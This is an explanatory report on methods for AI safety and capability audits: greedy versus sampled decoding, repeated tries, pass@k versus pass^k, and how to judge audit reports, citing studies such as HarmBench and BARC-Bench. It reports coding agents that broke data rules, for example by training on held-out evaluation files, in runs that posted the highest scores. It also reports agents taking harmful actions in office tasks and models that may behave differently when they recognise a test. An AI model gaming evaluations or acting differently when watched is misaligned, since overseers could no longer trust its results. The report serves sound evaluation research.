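A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can break into a computer when a skilled user tries to make it do so. A conduct test measures what a system usually does, or checks whether it ever does something forbidden. Auditors should test conduct under the deployed decoding rule. In capability tests, they should look for the decoding rule and number of tries that give the best result, because a determined user would do the same.

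How an audit should score repeated tries depends on whether the user can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can run 100 generated programs against a computer and see which one works, so one success in 100 is enough. But it's hard to tell which of 100 different sets of instructions for making a toxin is right, so in that case the success rate of a single try matters more.

### Greedy and sampled scores on benchmarks

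*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with untruncated sampling at temperature 1 on seven benchmarks. It tested GPT-4-Turbo and several open models, with 16 to 128 samples per question. Greedy decoding scored higher on most tasks. The gap was usually largest in programming and smallest where the answers were short or multiple-choice.

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy score | Average sampled score |
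|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | HumanEval | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 26.8 | 29.2 |

The last two rows are exceptions. On AlpacaEval, every model except Mistral-7B scored higher with sampling. The decoding rule can also change which model looks more capable. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but lost 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

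Song and colleagues don't know why greedy decoding usually wins, and in one of their examples it got the right answer by luck. A course of ten karate classes costs $60, and the question is how many classes a boy can miss before the price exceeds $10 per class. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, which is correct, while 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. But the model got 4 by subtracting the $6 price per class from the 10 classes.

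For a capability test, results from many samples matter more. Llama-3-8B solved 67.6% of the GSM8K problems under greedy decoding, but at least one of 128 samples was correct for 98.3% of them. When a reward model, a program that scores answers, picked the best sample, accuracy was about 85%. On HumanEval, at least one sample was correct for 92.1% of the problems, but the reward models' picks were correct for only about 61%, hardly better than the greedy score. An auditor who reports only the greedy score would greatly understate what a user who can check the answers could get from the model.

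### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

Reasoning models can fail badly under greedy decoding because they may repeat the same text until they reach the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, using problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as a loop if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times.

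All the open reasoning models tested looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, although QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%.

Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a simple model of imperfect learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof, 70% of the training texts take the correct next step and 30% restate a known fact. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and a weak model can't distinguish it from four other candidates. The model therefore splits the 70% evenly, giving each of the five candidates a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Greedy decoding picks the restatement, which leaves the model in nearly the same position, so it may pick the restatement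 again. Each repetition also raises the probability that the model assigns to another one.

Sampling lets the model escape, which is why providers usually suggest temperatures from 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap because, at high temperatures, the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

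Loops are a particular problem in tests of dangerous capabilities because the tasks tend to be hard. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. A loop counts as a failure in a capability test and as a safe answer in a conduct test, so an audit that uses greedy decoding could make a model look less capable and better behaved than it is. The auditor should count loops separately.

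### Choosing a temperature for repeated tries

The best temperature depends on how many tries the user has. Suppose half of a set of tasks are easy and half are hard. At a low temperature, the model solves each easy task 90% of the time and each hard one 0.1% of the time. At a higher temperature, the figures are 70% and 3%. With one try per task, the model solves an average of about 45% of the tasks at the low temperature and 36.5% at the higher one. With 100 tries per task, it solves about 55% at the low temperature and 98% at the higher one.

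Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied this trade-off in four open models with up to 20 billion parameters, using questions on programming, mathematics and what people believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the model either always solved it at temperature 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or never solved it at temperature 0 and did best at some higher temperature. Unless rounding on the server changed the output, repeating a test at temperature 0 would never reveal that the model can solve questions of the second kind.

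An auditor could also spread the tries over several temperatures. The best mix did about 10% better than any one fixed temperature for at least some numbers of tries, but most of that advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues chose the single temperature to suit the number of tries. The choice of temperature depended mainly on questions that take about as many tries as the user has, because users nearly always solve much easier questions and almost never solve much harder ones. It is therefore reasonable to choose the temperature in a pilot, even if the pilot's mix of easy and hard tasks differs somewhat from the main test's.

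Neither the auditor nor an ordinary user can choose a hosted model's temperature if the provider fixes it. A provider worried that its weights could be stolen should still test capabilities internally at several temperatures.

In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two unnamed models on hacking challenges at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten attempts per task. One model did worse above 0.85, while the other hardly changed. The second model's top-p and top-k limits may explain the difference, because they removed unlikely tokens that would otherwise be sampled more often at high temperatures.

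On one set of 79 tasks, the two models succeeded on some of their ten attempts and failed on others for 39 and 45 tasks, respectively. Attempts beyond the fifth barely reduced the uncertainty in the average success rate. This finding is useful for estimating an average but not for ruling out a capability, because a model that solves a task once in 50 tries on average has an 82% chance of failing all ten attempts.

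### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated attempts at a task. pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the probability of success in all k. The earlier formula for the chance of harm in k tries also estimates pass@k, with successes in place of harmful outputs. If an auditor runs a task b times and sees s successes, the estimate for the other measure is

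pass^k = C(s, k) / C(b, k)

The auditor then averages each estimate over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of ten runs on a task, its pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, but its pass^3 is only 20/120, or 17%.

Real agents show similar gaps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) contains planning problems like those a company might face in its operations.

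| Agent's model and tasks | k | Average success in one try | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software repairs | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, software repairs | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, hard planning problems | 3 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

Pass@k is the natural measure of dangerous capability if the user can recognise a success. To measure conduct, where a success is a run without a violation, the auditor needs pass^k. The chance of at least one violation in k runs is then one minus pass^k.

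Using pass@k to measure conduct can even reverse a ranking. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 110 office tasks that an agent could complete in a harmful way. In one, the agent has to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing the reason on a shared calendar. Each agent tried each task five times, and a run counted as safe if the agent stopped to ask the user.

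GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five runs on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe in at least one run on 51.8% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One safe run is a weak standard, since few employers would accept an agent that avoided harm in only one of five attempts.

These rates are probably worse than in ordinary office work, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The pass^k metric also doesn't show how often a single run goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra had at least one violation on 30 tasks, so anywhere from 30 to 150 of its 550 runs could have been unsafe. An auditor should therefore also publish the number of violations for each task.

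### Small risks over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, sending messages and running programs, in one run. Small risks build up over these steps just as they do over repeated tries. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a forbidden action, the chance of at least one is about 18% over 200 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk of a 200-step run below 1%, the risk per step must be below about 0.005%.

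A greedy run may show none of this risk. If some permitted action is more probable than the forbidden one at every step, the greedy agent never takes the forbidden action, however long it runs. But if the forbidden action is the most probable one at any step on the greedy agent's path, that agent is certain to take it, whereas a sampled agent might not.

In practice the risk probably varies between steps. An agent might be safe for 199 steps and have an 18% chance of a violation at the one step where it handles a password. The total risk is the same as if it were spread evenly across the steps, but the remedy is much simpler. If the auditor can save the state of the test environment, they can study such a step efficiently by restarting just before it and sampling it many times. This covers only the situations that earlier runs reached, so the auditor still needs many complete runs.

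### Why repeated runs take different paths

An agent's early choices determine what it sees later. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. With probability 0.6 it first reads a note that lists protected folders, and then it never deletes one. With probability 0.4 it starts deleting at once, and 60% of those runs delete a protected folder. A sampled agent therefore deletes a protected folder in 24% of runs, while the greedy agent never does because it always reads the note first.

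Now suppose a network fault stops the note from loading in 2% of runs. Without the note, the agent's most probable action is to delete a protected folder, so the greedy agent always does. Its violation rate is 2%, even though it makes no random choices, and a single greedy run would miss the problem 98% of the time.

Test environments vary in other ways too. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), another language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions, so the agent may get different information in each run. For the tests of fraud and data leaks, Seah and colleagues wrote their simulated tools by hand because tools imitated by a language model gave varying results. Handwritten tools make agents easier to compare but hide failures that depend on an unusual response from a tool.

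Even in a stable environment, rounding on the server can make greedy runs diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same repair task. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

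Greedy decoding usually delays the point at which two runs diverge but doesn't prevent them from diverging. For DeepSWE, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both positions were close to the start because the runs were so long.

### Greedy and sampled agents compared

Few studies directly compare greedy and sampled agents. In the largest, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They ran every task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at each model's recommended temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs.

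With one scaffold, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With the other, it solved 34.4% and 19.2%. A greedy capability test would have understated its solve rate at temperature 1 by more than a third. Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern on most benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the gap to random exploration of different solutions. Repetition loops might also contribute, but this comparison can't separate the two causes.

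Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings, scoring 63.5% and 63.8% on the first scaffold. However, its recommended temperature is only 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, so the result is weak evidence about higher temperatures.

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2025) compared the refusal rates of eight models at temperatures of 0 and 0.6 on 375 harmful tasks. In one version of the test, the agent chose its own tools, and in the other it was given the right tool for each step. The refusal rates differed by less than 2.5 percentage points in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often at temperature 0. When given the tools, it refused 78.1% of tasks at temperature 0 and 87.5% at 0.6.

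The evidence from Ma and colleagues supports the claim that average refusal rates usually changed little, which is narrower than their conclusion that an agent's safety response is highly deterministic. Averages can stay similar while many tasks flip in opposite directions, as happened in the chatbot studies. Four of the 16 comparisons are also doubtful, because they involve GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini, and OpenAI's API rejected any temperature other than 1 for GPT-5.

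Ma and colleagues also found that some agents appeared safer on complex tasks only because they couldn't complete them. Auditors should therefore record whether a harmless run ended in a refusal or a technical failure, since a more capable version of an agent that failed might complete the harmful task. Neither study measures how often greedy and sampled agents take rare forbidden actions during ordinary work, and evidence on this is hard to find.

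### How much results vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each, and the best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the variation. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

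Results for individual tasks vary much more between runs than overall scores do. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent based on GLM-5.1. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the agent passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web development at temperature 0, two runs of one model gave different verdicts on 113 of 980 tasks, and two runs of another differed on 104 of 820.

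The same caution applies to safety tests with stable totals. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attacks on an agent three times, and the overall success rate stayed fairly steady. In 27 of the 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But each category had only about two attacks, so that count had little room to vary.

Consistency is also a poor substitute for safety. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs. If an auditor applied this formula to the rate of violations, an agent that broke a rule every time would get a perfect 1, and one that broke it in 1% of runs would get 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic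 failures.

Rare violations show up only when someone repeats the same task many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. In comparisons based on three runs, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

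In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on using data, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation. At that rate, a sample of three runs would include at least one violation 9% of the time, and a sample of 52 runs would include at least one 82% of the time.

Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. A user who makes several attempts and keeps the best result could therefore select a run that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs before choosing the best of the rest. An auditor who reports the best of several attempts as a measure of capability should also check every attempt for violations first and report how many there were.

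## Judging a finished audit report

Most people who rely on a safety audit can't rerun the tests, so they have to use the report alone to judge what the results support. The answers to five questions matter most.

| Question | What a reader can't tell without the answer |
|---|---|
| Which decoding rule did the auditor use? | Which outputs the result describes, and whether it is comparable with another audit |
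| How many outputs did the auditor collect for each input? | How common a harmful output could be without showing up in the test |
| Which figure does the report give? | Whether a percentage refers to single answers or to repeated tries |
| Which judge decided what was harmful, and did people check its verdicts? | How many of the failures are real, and how many the judge missed |
| Do the tested settings match the deployed ones? | How the system behaves for its users |

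Suppose a report gives an "attack success rate" of 5%. If the auditor drew one answer per request, about one answer in 20 was harmful. But the auditor may have drawn 100 answers per request and counted any request with at least one harmful answer. In that case, if all requests had the same harm rate, a single answer would be harmful only about 0.05% of the time. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues discuss this problem in *Position*, a critique of safety tests for language models, and want researchers to distinguish clearly between single-trial and many-trial results.

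Even a stated temperature can be wrong. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a study of AI agents that do financial work, discloses that some requests to Claude models omitted the intended temperature, so the provider's default applied even though the logs recorded 0. A report is more convincing if it reproduces a request exactly as the auditor sent it.

Other settings can matter as much as the temperature. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, showed that answer length could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable versions of the software setup, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. Two reports with the same stated decoding rule may therefore not be comparable.

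A report also needs to do more than name its judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million outputs and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. Changing the judge could reverse the ranking of two models. Beyer and colleagues suggest having people check a small sample, such as 100 outputs, for each new attack or defence.

An agent's deployed settings include its tools and data. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes rerunning an agent on saved tool responses from rerunning it on live data that has changed. A report should state which test the auditor ran.

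### Arguments for modal tests

Some researchers want deterministic outputs because regulated companies have to account for their decisions. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, recommend that financial companies run all production AI systems at a temperature of 0. They argue that a bank must be able to reproduce a credit decision months or years later and show that identical customer profiles lead to identical decisions.

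One study tested five models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on three financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature 0, the two smallest models produced identical outputs every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. The study concludes that small models suit regulated work better.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. By their own confidence interval, sixteen identical runs are compatible with a true consistency as low as 81%. Model size also may not be the cause of the inconsistency. Horace He and colleagues got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters after fixing the order in which the software adds numbers.

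A more basic objection is that a system can repeat a bad decision perfectly. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a small model at temperature 0 got a perfect reproducibility score on 32 applications but approved all of them, including 12 that the historical program used for comparison denies.

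Perfect consistency can also hide nearly even probabilities. If a single token decides each case, and the model's probability of approval is 51% for one applicant and 49% for another, greedy decoding always approves the first and always rejects the second. A bank that needs a record of its decisions can store every input and output instead of relying on regenerating the outputs.

Another argument for modal tests is that they take less compute. *HarmBench* adopted greedy decoding to make evaluation more efficient, since each test prompt then needs only one answer. How much compute this saves depends on the rest of the audit. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request, runs the network forward 256,000 times per request with its default settings. A 500-token answer takes another 500 runs, so drawing ten answers instead of one would add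 less than 2% to the total. Without such a search, it would multiply the number of runs by about ten.

Laboratories may also find it easier to compare results if they all use greedy decoding, but they could instead agree to draw ten samples at temperature 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* distinguishes "bitwise determinism", in which every run gives exactly the same output, from "distributional reproducibility", in which the rates of different outcomes stay the same. Comparing harm rates requires only distributional reproducibility. Greedy outputs can still differ between runs because of rounding, and outside laboratories can't select greedy decoding for the leading hosted models.

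The argument from deployment is much harder to answer. When a controller runs with its noise off, or an application runs at temperature 0, a modal test examines what users will get. The same argument supports sampled tests for products that sample.

### Arguments for sampled tests

Beyer and colleagues call greedy testing unrealistic because chatbots normally sample their answers. They argue that it makes models look safer than they are, and cite Scholten and colleagues as evidence. They add that an attack prompt that succeeds under greedy decoding may not work reliably when the model samples. A greedy test can therefore exaggerate or hide the danger of a particular prompt.

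One objection to testing many samples is that each additional sample gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. Beyer and colleagues accept this, and want researchers who report results from many trials to account for false alarms and check flagged outputs by hand wherever possible.

Providers may also notice a user who sends hundreds of nearly identical requests, so an attack that needs many tries may be less practical than the test suggests. An auditor can check this by testing the product with its monitoring switched on. But monitoring for repeated requests offers little protection when many people each ask once, and some of them will receive the rare harmful answer.

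*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that developers shouldn't aim for exact repetition by default. Its argument that deterministic runs understate the risk of rare harmful outputs doesn't apply to products that always use greedy decoding.

The other safety argument in *Stochastic CHAOS* does apply to deterministic products. Once someone finds a prompt that breaks such a system, the prompt will work every time. But the developer can also reproduce the failure easily and check whether a repair works. The paper grants that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some scientific audits. These uses are compatible with measuring harm rates by sampling.

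Beyer and colleagues also present objections to their own position. Small tests that need few resources let academics try ideas quickly, and they can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. A test of 50 requests with greedy decoding may show that a new attack works, although it can't show that a model is safe.

Models may change their answers when they recognise a test, in which case researchers might learn more by studying the models' internal workings. This problem affects both sampled and modal tests. A reader should check whether the auditor looked for signs that the model recognised the test.

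### What published audits do

Early safety benchmarks usually relied on greedy decoding. Following several 2023 papers, *HarmBench* used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 language models. It also fixed answer length at 512 tokens, which removed one source of disagreement between studies. According to a 2026 conference paper by Beyer and colleagues, greedy decoding is still the dominant choice in research on attacks against language models.

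Current benchmarks differ in how they generate outputs. WatchPoint, the web-development test, uses a temperature of 0, while BARC-Bench, the test of harmful office tasks, runs each task five times. The examples in NVIDIA's software documentation, *Evaluation Configuration Parameters*, also differ. They use a temperature of 0.01 for academic benchmarks and 1, 5 or 10 outputs per prompt for safety tests. Because these are only examples, readers can't tell which decoding rule was used if a report names the software but not its settings.

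News coverage of a benchmark tends to focus on the headline results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale tested about 30 models, which were typically about 50% accurate. It also found that models answered most questions even when they recognised that the information could be used for harm.

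To interpret that last finding, a reader needs to know how many responses Scale collected per question. One response per question could show that models usually answer, but not which questions they answer only occasionally.

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what the large developers disclose. The practices it lists include reporting pass@5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

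Five tries can be reasonable for measuring a capability, but they are very few for testing refusals. If a model refuses a request five times out of five, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate for that request is still about 45%. Someone reading a 2026 system card from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google should look for the number of tries beside each refusal result, and not assume that the capability tests used the same number. The card should also state the decoding rule, because a company can test its own model with settings that its customers can't choose.

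### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists the number of trials per test item as a setting and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also notes that assessments of serious risks may focus on the best or worst behaviour instead of the average.

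The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They argue that a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. They ran each task five times in their tests of 14 leading models, which is enough to expose this inconsistency but not to find rare violations.

In AI 800-3, NIST analyses results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that separates several sources of variation. It reports that in many cases this method quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

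National AI security institutes and similar bodies have published more specific advice together. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) represents the work of nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, and the European Union. Its recommendations cover most of the five questions:

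- Evaluators should document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k, and remember that results vary even at temperature 0.
- They should run several trials per item and record the number. The guide sets no minimum and tells them to weigh the number against their budget.
- They should state how they combined the trials, for example by an average, a majority vote or pass@k.
- They should compare an automatic judge's verdicts with those of people on a representative sample.
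- They should record which provider served the model and whether its safeguards were on.

The Network also recommends that test conditions reflect practical use as far as possible, and that evaluators who try several prompts or settings choose among them on one set of items and report results from another. Otherwise, the final figure may partly reflect settings that happened to suit the test items.

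However, the guide mainly covers capability tests. It explicitly excludes tests of refusals, of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and of agents, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. An auditor testing refusals can use the guide's advice on decoding, but can't cite it as an official standard for how many samples to draw.

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires "high scientific and technical rigour" when companies that sign the code test models that pose systemic risks. According to the chapter's glossary, companies can demonstrate this by, for example, using large enough samples, disclosing the test conditions, repeating tests under different conditions, and documenting how the test environment differs from real use. The glossary does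 not specify a temperature or a number of runs.

Under the code, companies must keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least ten years after releasing a model. But they need to publish only a summary, with sensitive details removed if they choose, and only where the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks. If a public summary omits the number of samples, the company may still have recorded it. The reader can ask, and should treat the number as unknown until the company answers.

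### Two reports assessed

Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* answers most of the five questions, while *HarmBench* leaves larger gaps for someone who wants to know how a chatbot treats its users. The table covers the main experiment in each paper. For *DFAH-Bench*, this is a July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Question | *DFAH-Bench* | *HarmBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule | Provider's defaults, with no sampling settings sent | Greedy, 512 tokens |
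| Outputs per input | Three runs per case | One answer per test prompt |
| Figure | Share of runs with the most common decision, and share with the most common sequence of steps | Share of test prompts that produced the harmful behaviour |
| Judge | A program that compares decisions and steps; no independent check that decisions were correct | A specially trained Llama 2 model, which the researchers checked against human labels, and a separate program for copyright |
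| Match with deployment | Default settings, but invented cases and a test program | Poor for chatbots that sample |

Khatchadourian gave each model 50 cases of suspicious transactions and 50 of faulty financial data. Terra's decisions agreed 95.1% of the time and Sonnet's 94.2%. He also compared their steps (the tools they used, the information they sent to each tool, and the results), which agreed only 51.5% of the time for Terra and 45.0% for Sonnet.

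In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always passed the problem to a person. But in one run it searched for past cases with a different term and found none, while its searches in the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. A reader who saw only the decision would not know that it was based on less evidence in one run.

The report discloses that Khatchadourian left out 30 of the 600 runs because some of the cases had invalid records, and that one part of the test fell just short of the planned number of cases. In a separate experiment, he tested whether his agreement score would reveal missing records by deleting the first recorded tool call from each of 48 runs. The score remained perfect, but comparing the records with a second log exposed all 48 deletions. An auditor who reports high agreement should therefore also show that the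 logs are complete.

With only three runs, an agent that chose between two decisions by coin toss would average 75% agreement, so the score tends to look high. Three runs are also too few to reveal rare dangerous decisions. No independent expert checked which decisions were right, so the results support a claim about consistency at default settings but don't show that either model is safe for a bank to use.

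*HarmBench* clearly states its decoding rule, answer length and judge. It counts an answer as harmful if it is a clear attempt to fulfil the request, even if the result doesn't work, such as a computer virus with faulty code. The success rate therefore measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and a reader can't infer from it how much useful help an attacker would get.

The larger gap is that one greedy answer per prompt doesn't let a reader estimate the harm rate of a chatbot that samples and is used repeatedly. Beyer and colleagues also found that widely used attack software, including *HarmBench*'s, often fails to filter out text that a user couldn't send to a chatbot, so some of the recorded successes may be impossible to reproduce in practice.

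An auditor could fill much of this gap by reusing the benchmark's requests with a current judge. The auditor would remove the impossible prompts, draw repeated samples through the deployed service, and have people check the answers the judge flags.
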